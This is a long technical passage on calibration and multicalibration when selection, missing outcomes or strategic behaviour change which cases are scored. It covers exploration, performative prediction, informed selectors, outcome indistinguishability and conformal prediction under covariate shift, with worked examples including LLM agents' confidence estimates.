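The remedy is to attempt some tasks that would be declined based on their score. The idea goes back to work by Helmbold and colleagues on "apple tasting", where the only way to learn whether an apple is good is to eat it. As *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) explains, they proposed turning some rejections into acceptances at random, with a probability that falls over time. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise recommend decision rules that give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) summarizes their result that a lender can learn the best policy from its existing policy's data if the existing policy explores in this way.

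Suppose the agent attempts each task it would otherwise decline with probability 2%. Each outcome from these attempts then stands for 50 declined tasks. The density ratio can't exceed 50, so the basic inequality applies again. If the score's multicalibration error on the labelled tasks is 0.001, its calibration error over all tasks offered is at most 0.05, provided the class of groups contains the reweighting. (Conformal methods for data that a system collects itself also rely on knowing such probabilities.)

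The cost of exploration depends on how much each failure costs. If success earns a dollar and failure loses one, a task with a 30% chance of success loses an average of 40 cents per attempt. Measuring the success rate to within 5 points takes about 400 attempts, which would cost $160. If the true rate turned out to be 80%, the agent would earn an average of 60 cents on each later attempt and soon make more than that. The time required may be a bigger problem, because at a 2% exploration rate, it takes 20,000 offers of one kind of task to produce 400 attempts. Lowering the exploration rate over time saves money, but the agent then takes longer to notice that a new version can do something the old one couldn't. If a failed migration could destroy a customer's records, even a 2% chance of an attempt may be unacceptable outside a test environment.

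### Multicalibration with missing outcomes

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, give the first online multicalibration methods that work when some outcomes stay hidden. In their lending example, the bank learns whether an applicant repays only if the forecast was high enough for a loan. Their method works roughly like this:

1. In a small random fraction e of rounds, replace the usual forecast with one that guarantees an observed outcome, such as a high chance of repayment.
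2. In those rounds, work out the error that the usual forecast would have made, and multiply it by 1/e so that it also stands for the other rounds.
3. Use only these weighted errors to update the method, ignoring outcomes that happen to be visible in other rounds.

The guarantee covers every round, including those with hidden outcomes. Over T rounds with exploration rate e, the replacement forecasts add an error of up to about eT, and learning from few weighted outcomes adds about √T/e. Setting e to T^(−1/4) makes the two equal and gives a total error of about T^(3/4). For a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the method explores 3.2% of the time and has an average error of 0.03. If every outcome were visible, the average error would be 0.001.

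These figures apply to one group and score band at a time, so they aren't comparable with the T^(2/3) rate for the sum over all confidence values. The method also assumes that each outcome is fixed before the forecaster chooses its probabilities, whereas the adversary in the last section could see those probabilities before choosing the outcome.

Replacing the forecast means deliberately reporting a wrong score in 3.2% of rounds. A bank that controls its lending decisions could avoid this error by keeping the forecast unchanged and granting some loans at random, though it would still lose money on the bad loans.

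Late outcomes do less harm than missing ones. For a broad family of groups, Farina and Perdomo show that the total error grows with the square root of the sum of the number of rounds and the total delay. At that rate, if every outcome arrives 100 rounds late, the average error over a million rounds is about 0.01. Agents whose tasks take days can therefore keep making forecasts while earlier tasks are still running.

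### Agents that choose their own tasks

Most measurements of agents' confidence use tasks that researchers assigned. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) let the models choose which tasks to attempt. They offered each model a sequence of nine contracts for Python programming tasks, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It learned the outcome only if it accepted. The researchers picked tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. They ran 512 sequences.

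Every model remained overconfident through the ninth contract, even after being shown its own failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth. Like most of the models that improved, it earned more mainly by accepting fewer contracts. It did not get better at distinguishing the tasks it could solve from those it could not.

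Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their stated estimates. The problem was the estimates, so correcting them should improve the choices. But the models were averse to risk, and a small fall in confidence caused a large fall in acceptances. In a longer run, the models could stop accepting contracts, and so stop seeing outcomes, before their estimates were right. Nine contracts are too few to test that. The researchers had also turned off the models' extended reasoning to get estimates made before any attempt. They measured overconfidence on all the contracts offered, including those the model declined.

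On the assigned coding tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success before starting at 99% on average, but it succeeded on only 22% of them. Scores like these suggest that, with a confidence cut-off, it would decline almost no tasks. It would then collect plenty of outcomes, which could at least be used to correct its overconfidence.

Correcting this overconfidence, however, could stop an agent from collecting data. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work, it gave an average success probability of 73%, against an actual success rate of 35%. Fitting a Platt curve to these scores reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one only 58% of the time, so most of the corrected scores were probably close to 35%. Estimates made before the attempt did little better, at 62%. If an agent corrected those estimates in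 the same way and attempted only tasks scoring above 50%, it would decline nearly all of them. It would be well calibrated but would stop producing data, like the search engine when its forecast falls below 0.25.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related point that an agent's confidence is useful to the extent that it guides action, which a constant score can't do. One way to get more informative scores is to train them on outcomes, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* does. The agent already attempts each training task several times, so collecting these outcomes requires no extra runs. In deployment, however, tasks the agent declines produce no outcomes to train on.

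### When the forecast changes the outcome

In all the cases so far, the forecast determined which outcomes became visible, but didn't change an ad's click rate or an agent's chance of completing a given task. A forecast can also influence the outcome itself, which researchers call *performativity*. Suppose an agent double-checks its work only when its confidence is below 50%, and succeeds 80% of the time with double-checking and 40% without. With any score of 50% or higher, the agent skips the check and succeeds 40% of the time, while with any lower score it double-checks and succeeds 80% of the time. No single score is right, even though there is only one kind of task and every outcome is visible.

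In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) avoid this circularity by forecasting the outcome separately for each possible decision. The agent would report an 80% chance of success with double-checking and 40% without, and both forecasts can be right. Their main example is a school district that predicts which students will graduate so that it can help those at risk. If the help works, a prediction of failure looks wrong afterwards. Forecasting the outcome under each form of help avoids this problem and lets the district use the forecasts to choose what to do.

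Formally, an input x comes from a fixed distribution, someone makes a decision d from a finite list, and the outcome is positive with probability p*(x, d). The function p* may be too complicated to learn. Kim and Perdomo therefore ask for a simpler predictor that leads to good decisions for many users with different goals. Each user has a *loss function*, which assigns a cost to each combination of input, decision and outcome, and takes the decision with the lowest predicted loss. The predictor must pass two tests for every loss function on a chosen list:

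- For every rule in a comparison class, the predicted average loss must be within ε of the average loss the rule would actually incur.
- The same must hold for the rule that the predictor itself recommends.

The proof that this is enough takes three steps. The second test ensures that the recommended rule's actual loss is close to its predicted loss. That predicted loss is no higher than any other rule's, because the recommended rule minimizes predicted loss. The first test ensures that the predicted loss of every rule in the comparison class is close to its actual loss. The recommended rule is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best rule in the class.

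Kim and Perdomo prove that such a predictor always exists. Its size depends on how complicated the loss functions and comparison rules are, the number of possible decisions, and 1/ε², but not on how complicated p* is. They also give a learning algorithm that, like the multicalibration loop, looks for a failed test and corrects the predictor. A third theorem covers changes in the mix of inputs that have outside causes, as long as the class of tests includes the corresponding weights. If some inputs can become 20 times as common, the bound on the predictor's size grows by a factor of 400.

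The learning algorithm needs data from a randomized trial, in which chance determines the decision made about each person. Even with such data, a poorly chosen model can fail. Suppose there are two kinds of student and two support programmes, and students graduate 90% of the time in the programme that suits them and 10% of the time in the other. In a randomized trial, half of each kind of student graduates, and so does half of each programme. A logistic regression with separate terms for student type and programme, but none for their combination, predicts 50% for everyone. This prediction is calibrated for each type and each programme, but it does not help the school assign students. The first test would expose the failure if the comparison class contained the rule "give each student the suitable programme". Under that rule, the predicted graduation rate would be 50% and the actual rate 90%.

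The theorems assume that decisions affect outcomes but don't affect which inputs arrive. Kim and Perdomo explicitly exclude *strategic classification*, where people change their own features to get a better decision. For example, a loan applicant might open extra accounts to raise a credit score. The same assumption also excludes cases where users see a language model's confidence scores and start asking it different questions.

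## Selection rules that no class of groups covers

The ε/γ guarantee holds when a weighted sum of groups approximates the selection rule. Some rules depend on facts that aren't in the input, so no group can express them. Others depend only on the input, but the developer can't find them or has no data on the inputs they select. In these cases, a score with almost no multicalibration error can be badly wrong on the selected inputs.

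### A selector who knows the answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 80% confidence, and gets 800 of them right. A competitor has looked up the correct answers and wants the model to look bad. If the competitor keeps 500 answers, including all 200 wrong ones, the model's accuracy on them is 300/500, or 60%. If the competitor keeps only the 200 wrong answers, the accuracy is zero.

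In general, let γ be the fraction that the selector keeps among inputs with confidence p. Wrong answers make up 1 − p of those inputs, so accuracy on the inputs kept can fall to

max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/γ)

It can't fall further, because the selector has run out of wrong answers to include. This gives the following worst cases:

| Confidence (p) | Keeps 80% | Keeps 50% | Keeps 20% | Keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
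| 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 75% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 65% | 56% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

High scores remain reliable unless the selector picks only a very small fraction of the questions. For a selection as rare as the 200 questions about the developer's servers, every answer could be wrong even with a score of 99.9%.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, study the general problem of how badly a model can do on any subpopulation that is defined by a chosen set of attributes Z and makes up at least a given share of the data. They average the loss over everything Z leaves out, then average the result over the part of the population of that size where it is highest. The result is most pessimistic when Z includes the outcome itself. In that case, if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right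 one, it reduces to the formula above.

Most selectors don't know every outcome. Suppose the law firm's two associates disagree on half of the legal questions. The model gets 40% of the contested questions and 90% of the others right, and it reports 65% confidence on every question. If the firm sends only the contested half, the model's accuracy is 40%. A selector who knew every outcome could lower it to 30% by choosing a different half.

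Li and colleagues also reverse the calculation to find the smallest subpopulation for which the worst case is still acceptable. If a customer can tolerate 70% accuracy on answers marked 80%, and the selector may know which answers are wrong, that accuracy is guaranteed only when the selector keeps at least 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, of those answers.

### Doctors, lawyers and other informed selectors

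Experts often know things that the data leave out. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) looked for such knowledge in emergency-room decisions about 2,893 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals can rate these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine inputs, such as whether the patient has liver disease. The researchers sorted the patients into 669 sets that matched on all nine. Any predictor that uses only these inputs must give everyone in a set the same risk, but within these sets, physicians' decisions to admit or discharge tended to correlate with which patients suffered an adverse event.

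Most of the sets contained only a few patients, so this comparison can't show which patients the physicians judged well. When the researchers grouped patients by risk score instead, the decisions remained informative at most scores, including those just above and below the recommended threshold for admission. If a doctor consulted the score only for patients who looked worse than their records, it would therefore tend to be too low. The physicians' decisions may also have affected which outcomes the data contain, a weakness described in the last section.

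A selector can do this damage without being more accurate than the score. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, studied predictions of whether groups of people had solved an escape-room puzzle. Human subjects saw a photo of each group, while the algorithms used 33 features extracted from it. They built a predictor that no decision tree of depth five or less could substantially improve at any score. The predictor was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best cohort of people. But among photos with about the same score, the people's guesses still helped predict which groups had succeeded.

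Private knowledge can also make a calibrated score confusing to use. Suppose a lawyer at the firm forms an opinion of each answer before seeing its score, and all four combinations below are equally common. The table gives the share of answers that are right:

| Lawyer's opinion | Score of 60% | Score of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 55% | 45% |
| Confident | 65% | 95% |

Both scores are calibrated, and the lawyer's opinion is a good guide. But among the doubtful answers, those with the higher score are less likely to be right. A lawyer who wants to file every answer with a better than even chance should therefore file doubtful answers that score 60% and reject doubtful answers that score 70%, which hardly anyone would think of doing. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even when the score equals the true probability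 given the recorded features, there are cases where every policy that trusts higher scores at least as much as lower ones is worse than the best policy.

### Applicants who change their inputs

*Strategic Classification* (2015) models gaming a score as a contest between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who then changes their features if the gain is worth it. The private fact here is the Contestant's original features.

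Suppose a lender's score predicts an 80% chance of repayment for applicants with several credit accounts and 50% for applicants with one. There are 200 applicants with several accounts. Another 100, who had one account, open a few more just before applying. The lender now sees 300 applicants with several accounts, of whom 160 + 50 = 210 will repay. Their repayment rate is 70%, but the score still predicts 80%. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that the new rate is always a weighted average of the original rates at the inputs people could have moved from. Gaming therefore changes both the mix of inputs and the chance of each outcome given the input, so it isn't covariate shift. More data on the new applicants would reveal the 70% rate but not which of the 300 had recently opened accounts.

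The result is different if the change affects the outcome. For example, paying off debts may make an applicant more likely to repay. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that if people change only features that cause the outcome, and those features are independent of the hidden causes, then only the mix of inputs changes. Multicalibration can handle that if its class can represent the new mix. But independence is a demanding condition. If people with little debt also tend to have secure jobs, then someone who pays off a debt looks like them but doesn't gain a secure job by doing so.

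A lender can plan for gaming by choosing its published rule based on how people are likely to respond. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), finding the best such rule is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. However, *Strategic Classification* shows that for a natural class of gaming costs, the lender can get arbitrarily close to the best result using only labelled examples.

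### Outcomes that only a key-holder can predict

Even a selector who sees exactly the same input as the predictor may get more out of it. Alur, Raghavan and Shah compared eight algorithms with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. The task was to detect atelectasis, a full or partial collapse of a lung. On 148 of the images, every algorithm reported the condition. The radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in this set who didn't have it, although they also missed 16%, 27% and 7% of those who did. They were looking at the same X-rays as the algorithms. (The reference diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, which may favour human readers.)

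Cryptography provides an extreme version. A *pseudorandom function* takes an input and a secret key and returns 0 or 1. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the key can tell its values from coin flips. Suppose such a function, applied to the question, determines whether a model's answer is right, and the score is 50% on every question.

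This score is multicalibrated, up to a negligible error, for every group that an efficient algorithm can compute without the key. If the model got noticeably more than half of the questions in some such group right, membership in that group would help predict the function, which is supposed to be impossible without the key. But someone with the key can keep exactly the half of the questions that the model gets wrong, so accuracy on the kept questions is zero, the same as if they had looked up every answer.

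The question's text fully determines the outcome here, so the change is ordinary covariate shift. The basic inequality also still holds, because the key-holder's rule isn't in the class. If the developer added one group for each possible key, the guarantee would cover that rule. A few hundred labelled examples would normally be enough to identify the right key, but with a 128-bit key the developer might have to try 2¹²⁸ keys, so the obstacle is the computation needed to search a rich class.

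Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, show that something similar happens at every score, whatever determines the outcomes. For answers that a multicalibrated score rates at 80%, the rules in the class effectively cannot distinguish the outcomes from flips of a coin that comes up heads 80% of the time. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that about 40% of these answers form a *hardcore set*, on which no rule in the class predicts the outcome much better than chance. About half of the answers in the set are wrong, so it contains nearly all the wrong answers at that score. A more powerful selector who could recognize the set and keep only those answers would be left with about 50% accuracy. That is the lowest accuracy the private-knowledge formula allows when 40% of the answers are kept, since 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

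A developer can't cover every selection rule. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that unless a score equals the true probability almost everywhere, it is less accurate than a constant forecast on the inputs that some selection rule keeps. Such a rule keeps the inputs on which the score does badly.

Real users may be more predictable. In one of the paper's examples, a physician ignores an algorithm when a patient has high blood pressure, because it seems to underrate that risk, and another ignores it when a patient is 65 or older. If a simple class contains all such habits, a developer can build one predictor that is nearly optimal for every physician, with a larger error allowed for physicians who use it on fewer patients.

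### What a selector may look at

How strong a selector a score can withstand depends on how much computing the selector can do and how much access they have to the predictor. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, put both into one definition. A *distinguisher* is an algorithm that receives an input and an outcome, then accepts or rejects the pair. The outcome is either the real one or a fake one, which comes from a coin flip with probability p(x). A score satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every distinguisher A in a chosen class,

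|Pr[A accepts (x, real y)] − Pr[A accepts (x, fake y)]| ≤ ε

A selection rule w can serve as a distinguisher that accepts a pair when the rule keeps x and the outcome is positive. It accepts real pairs with probability E[w(x)·y] and fake pairs with probability E[w(x)·p(x)]. If these probabilities differ by at most ε, the multiaccuracy limit of ε/γ on the selected inputs follows.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate their four levels of access with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board may see only patients' files and outcomes, or also the program's prediction for each patient in the sample. At the next level, it may run the program on other patients, including made-up ones, and at the highest level it may read the code. The table gives the size of predictor that is enough at each level, measured as a circuit. Here s is the size of the distinguishers,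 q is the number of queries they make, and d is the length of the input in bits. Constant factors, including those in the exponents, are left out:

| Access | Equivalent condition | Size of predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outcomes | Multiaccuracy | s/ε² |
| Also the score of each input | Multicalibration | s/ε² |
| Also the scores of other inputs | None named | s·q^(1/ε²) |
| Also the predictor's code | None named | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

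Letting a selector see the score barely increases the size the predictor needs, but letting it make queries can increase that size greatly. With an ε of 0.1 and two queries, the predictor may have to be 2¹⁰⁰ times as large as the distinguishers. Selectors that make queries are common. Anyone who can call a scoring service can try several wordings of a question before choosing one, and best-of-N compares the scores of several answers.

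Much of this computation seems unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues construct a series of problems, each somewhat harder than the one before. A distinguisher can check an outcome for one problem by querying the predictor on easier ones and combining the outputs. The distinguisher does little work, but the predictor has to solve the whole series to pass. Under a standard assumption about how hard it is to count cliques (sets of points in a network that all connect to each other), no predictor whose size is a fixed polynomial in the distinguishers' size and 1/ε can always pass. For courts that use risk scores, Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the program, because they can then run much stronger tests than they could on past predictions.

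A score can withstand selectors more powerful than itself, as Dwork and Tankala (2025) prove in *Supersimulators*. For any yes-or-no function of an n-bit input, there is some size s and a predictor no larger than s that passes every test of size up to s¹⁰⁰, with an ε of 0.1. Older arguments seemed to rule this out, but they fixed the size first and then chose a function that was hard for it, whereas the new theorem lets s depend on the function. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists. Its bound on s is about n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰, and nobody could build or train a predictor of that size.

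At the other extreme, a developer can choose a small class that contains the selections that matter most. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, consider a self-driving car that has to detect obstructions. With an overall error rate of 1%, all the errors could be on pedestrians and parked vehicles. If recognizing these takes simpler rules than recognizing a plastic bag or a small branch, a class of simple distinguishers would catch the dangerous errors, even with too little data to fix the rest. Hu, Peale and Reingold also note that if the class instead contains every possible distinguisher, the largest difference equals the average distance between the score and the true probability, which is 0.5 in the pseudorandom example.

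### Inputs that the labelled data never contained

If the labelled data contain no questions on Portuguese maritime law, the law firm's questions on that subject have an infinite density ratio, and the guarantees based on reweighting don't cover them. No class of groups helps either, because a group of only these questions adds nothing to the multicalibration error, however wrong the score is on them.

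No method can solve this from the labelled data alone. Two models could give the same answers to every question in the source distribution, even though one is always right about Portuguese maritime law and the other is always wrong. Their labelled data would be identical, so any procedure would give them the same scores. A score of 80% on the maritime law questions would be 20 points too low for the first model and 80 points too high for the second. A score of 50% minimizes the worst-case error, at 50 points.

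The calibration error depends on how much of the selector's mix is new. Suppose 10% of the firm's questions concern Portuguese maritime law, the score on them is 80%, and every answer is wrong. If the calibration error on the other 90% is at most 0.02, the overall error is at most 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.10. For a user who asks only about Portuguese maritime law, the error is 0.8.

A type of question can also be missing from the sample by chance. If it makes up one in 10,000 source inputs, a random sample of 10,000 leaves it out 37% of the time. The density ratio is finite in this case, but the developer still has no outcomes for that type of question to learn from.

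People who game a score may also move into parts of the input space where the lender has no data. Horowitz and Rosenfeld let their system collect new labels as people respond to each version of the classifier. Their training method encourages people to move toward poorly covered regions, so that the system can observe outcomes there. Their experiments used synthetic data and real data with simulated responses, so they don't show how actual applicants would behave.

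A developer can detect this problem without labels. A propensity model like the one for the health surveys would assign a new kind of question a near-zero probability of having come from the source, and the system could then decline to give a score. This method cannot detect selection based on private knowledge, because the contested legal questions may look just like the others.

### Groups that include the outcome

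If selection changes the chance of each outcome, groups can be defined on inputs and outcomes together. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* replaces g(x) with a function h(x, y). For each target population, the class of these functions must contain the ratio of each pair's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. A score that is multicalibrated for this class is then nearly calibrated in every target, meaning that adjusting the score values can hardly reduce its squared error there.

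Such a score may not exist. For the contested legal questions, the ratio is 0.62 for right answers and 1.71 for wrong ones, because wrong answers are more common among them. With these weights, only a score of 40% has no error. But to be calibrated on all legal questions, the score has to be 65%. The text doesn't show whether the associates disagreed, so a single score can't meet both requirements. In the most extreme case, the outcome itself defines a group. A multicalibrated score would then have to equal the outcome on every input, which is impossible when outcomes are partly random.

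The method works when some feature of the input has the same relationship to the outcome in every population. Suppose a model answers 80% of short questions and 50% of long ones correctly at every company. Blunt wording is associated with right answers at one company, where the experts write bluntly, and with wrong answers at another. A score based only on length is calibrated for both companies, although each could get a more informative score of its own by also using wording. The paper proves that, up to small errors, finding a score that is multicalibrated for these joint groups is equivalent to finding such a stable relationship.

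The paper's algorithm did better than existing methods on real datasets for predicting poverty, personal income and power consumption. But its guarantee is loose, because a typical weighted gap of one point in the source data allows a typical gap of up to 14 points in a target. The developer also has to anticipate the targets. For the law firm, that means knowing how much more often the associates disagree on questions the model gets wrong, and anyone who knows that already has labelled data on their disagreements.

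### Giving the predictor what the selector knows

With such data, the developer can add the disagreement to the input. The score then becomes 40% on contested questions and 90% on the others, so the score the firm sees matches the accuracy it gets.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah propose a general version:

1. Divide the inputs into sets within which no rule in a chosen class predicts the outcome well.
2. Within each set, fit a simple curve from the expert's opinion to the outcome.
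3. For a new input, find its set and apply that set's curve to the expert's opinion.

If step 2 fits a straight line, the method's squared error within a set is lower than that of any rule in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between opinion and outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect sets. In the legal example, the covariance between disagreement and a right answer is 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.65) = −0.125, so squared error falls by 4 × 0.125² = 0.0625, from 0.2275 to 0.165. If the opinion adds nothing, the line is flat and the method ignores it.

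The covariance also gives a test for private knowledge. For classes of yes-or-no rules, if its magnitude exceeds √(α/2), where α is the error allowed in step 1, no rule in the class can account for what the expert knows about the outcome. With α = 0.01 the threshold is 0.07, which the associates would easily exceed. The test can't distinguish extra facts from better reasoning about the same text, but either would make the score misleading.

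Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose something similar for people who combine a score with their own judgement. They record each person's confidence before showing them the score, then multicalibrate the score using that confidence to define the groups. In the lawyer's case, the score would become 55% or 45% on doubtful answers and 65% or 95% on the others, and a higher score would again mean a better answer. Comparing four tasks with real decision-makers, they found signs that people decided better when the score was better aligned with their own confidence. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) used this method in a game where people guessed whether a card was red. Their final guesses depended on both their own confidence and the AI's, but the best results they could have achieved differed only minimally between the groups of players.

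This reply works only if the selector cooperates. An associate can tick a box, but a hostile key-holder won't hand over the key, and an applicant gaming a lender has a reason to hide the change.

### Labelling a sample of the selected inputs

The audit that Landesberg and Narayan recommend for new systems also works for new selectors, if the developer labels a random sample of the inputs that the selector sends. This can expose any of the failures above, because the developer doesn't need to know the selector's rule. Small samples are often enough. If the score is 65% and true accuracy is 40%, an accuracy estimate from 50 answers is typically off by only 7 points. Against the key-holder, 20 answers would be enough, because if the score of 50% were correct, the chance of 20 wrong answers in a row would be about one in a million.

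Checking each of ten confidence values, instead of only the overall average, takes about ten times as many labels. The audit also has to sample from each customer's questions. If contested questions from one law firm make up 1% of the service's traffic, a random sample of 1,000 questions contains about ten of them.

Developers can do some auditing before anyone selects cases. Li and colleagues first train a model to predict losses from the attributes Z, then use separate data to estimate the average loss over the share of cases with the highest predicted losses, correcting for errors in the predictions. Developers can use the result to reject fragile models before release. But the labelled data must include Z, so the audit can't detect a disagreement that nobody recorded.

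An audit of selected inputs also assumes that the selection rule stays the same. A key-holder who knows when the audit takes place can send ordinary questions until it ends, then send questions that the model fails. The audited sample will look well calibrated because it contains only the ordinary questions.

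## Guarantees built around a known selection rule, and abstention

Multicalibration covers every selection rule in a class, so the developer doesn't need to know which one is in use. A developer who knows the rule, or can at least run it, can correct for it directly, often with far fewer labelled examples. Most methods for this belong to conformal prediction, which returns a set or range of answers instead of a single probability.

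### The ranking argument

Suppose a garage uses a model to estimate repair bills and wants to quote a range that contains the final bill 90% of the time. It takes 99 past repairs that were not used to train the model and records how far off each estimate was. The 90th smallest error is $120, so for the next car the garage quotes the model's estimate plus or minus $120.

This works if the 99 old repairs and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning equally likely to arrive in any order. The next repair's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. It is at most $120 exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% chance.

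Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this works for any model. A bad model gives wide ranges, but they still contain the bill 90% of the time. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. The garage has to leave out the training repairs because a model's errors on its own training data tend to be too small. Full conformal prediction avoids setting data aside but requires a lot of computation. For each candidate bill, it adds the new repair with that bill to the training data, retrains the model, and keeps the candidate unless its error ranks among the largest 10%.

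The 90% is an average over all repairs. Suppose the ranges contain 780 of 800 bills for ordinary cars and 120 of 200 bills for vintage cars. That is 900 of 1,000 overall, or 90%, but for a collector who brings in only vintage cars, the ranges contain the bill just 60% of the time.

Selecting cases by their prediction sets can do more damage. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites drug-discovery data on which the sets were supposed to miss the truth 1% of the time. Among compounds whose set contained only "active", the ones a chemist would pursue, more than 30% of the sets were wrong. This is compatible with a 1% error rate across all compounds. In 1,000 compounds, that rate allows ten misses, and if only 30 sets contain just "active" and all ten misses are among them, a third of those sets are wrong.

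### No useful promise at every single input

Coverage of 90% at each individual input would protect against any selector that looks only at the input. But when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee this for every distribution and still be informative. Jin and Ren credit this result to Vovk and colleagues and to Barber and colleagues, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. At any input, a method with this guarantee must include each possible answer with a probability of at least 90%. For repair bills, this makes the range infinitely long at least 90% of the time. The garage could meet the same guarantee without any data by quoting "any amount" 90% of the time and an empty range otherwise.

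The proof uses an imaginary world that matches the real one, except that one repair in a million is on a particular car with a particular exact mileage, and its bill is always $5 million. The promise applies in that world too, so the range for that car must include $5 million at least 90% of the time. But a sample of 1,000 past repairs will not contain the car at least 99.9% of the time, and the data then look like data from the real world. In the real world, the method's range for that car must therefore include $5 million at least 89.9% of the time. Making the car rarer brings this figure arbitrarily close to 90%, and the argument works for any car and any bill.

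The theorem covers every continuous distribution of inputs, so a method that meets the guarantee can't give narrow ranges even when the data are simple. A developer can instead guarantee coverage within bins chosen in advance and rank the errors in each bin separately. Vintage cars would get their own threshold, and the developer would need at least nine past vintage repairs to get a finite range at the 90% level. Coverage can still fall below that level if a selector picks inputs from only part of a bin.

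### Weights for a known shift

Suppose the garage knows the density ratio between its new customers' cars and the cars in its records. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each old error by the ratio at its input. They weight the new case the same way and treat its error as infinite. The threshold is the smallest error at which the running total of the weights, added in order of error size, reaches 90% of the full total. If only the mix of inputs has changed, this restores coverage of at least 90%.

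The ranges also show when the old data can't support an answer. If the 99 old weights add up to 99 and the new car has a weight of 20, the new car holds 20/119, or 17%, of the total weight. The old errors hold only the other 83%, which is less than the required 90%, so the range is infinite.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits. With a target of 90%, ordinary ranges covered 90.2% of test cases. When they resampled the test cases to shift the distribution of two of the five input features, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting brought it back to 90.8%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves. A garage would have to estimate the weights from a large sample of its new customers' cars.

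Coverage also varied more from split to split, because a few heavily weighted examples can largely determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². If 90 old repairs have a weight of 0.5 and nine have a weight of 6, the effective sample size is about 28, although there are 99 repairs.

### Ranking a case against others the selector would pick

Some developers can't calculate a density ratio but can rerun the selector. Suppose a laboratory has measured 1,000 compounds and, from 100 new ones, picks the ten with the highest predicted activity. For each compound picked, Jin and Ren's method finds which of the 1,000 measured compounds the laboratory would have picked in its place. These compounds, about 100 of them, form the *reference set*, and the method ranks the new compound's error only against theirs. Given that the laboratory picked it, the new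 compound is exchangeable with those in the reference set, so the ranking argument gives 90% coverage among the compounds picked.

The rule may solve a budget problem or keep only cases with narrow preliminary ranges, as long as it doesn't depend on the order of the old cases. If the rule ignores the old outcomes, finding the reference sets takes at most about one rerun of the rule for each pair of an old and a new case, or 100,000 here. If the rule uses those outcomes, the method has to repeat the reruns for each possible outcome of the new case. Policy-aware calibration, the remedy for best-of-N, also runs the selector on labelled examples, but it fits a curve to the results. In Jin and Ren's experiments on drug discovery and health risks, ordinary prediction sets covered selected cases too rarely or too often, while their method's sets met the target.

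Other methods control the *false coverage rate*, the expected share of selected cases whose sets miss the truth, counted as zero when no case is selected. Jin and Ren point out that controlling this rate doesn't address selection when there is only one new case. If the laboratory picks the compound 5% of the time and the set is wrong on every pick, the false coverage rate is only 5%.

### When a trained model picks the next input

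Tibshirani and colleagues' weights assume that the new input is independent of the training data. That assumption fails if a model trained on those data is used to choose the new input. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, use the term *feedback covariate shift* for covariate shift in which the distribution of the new input depends on the training data. Their main example is an engineer who measures some proteins, trains a model on them, and uses the model to propose a protein better than any measured so far.

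The ranking argument swaps the new protein with an old one, but a swap would also change the model. If the engineer had trained on the new protein instead of old protein number 7, the model would have tended to propose different designs. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore weight protein 7 by the probability that this alternative model would have proposed it, divided by its probability in the original sampling. Since nobody has measured the new protein, the method repeats this calculation for each candidate value. With 96 old proteins and 111 candidate values, this would take more than 10,000 model fits, but Fannjiang and colleagues reduce the number to 97 for ridge regression.

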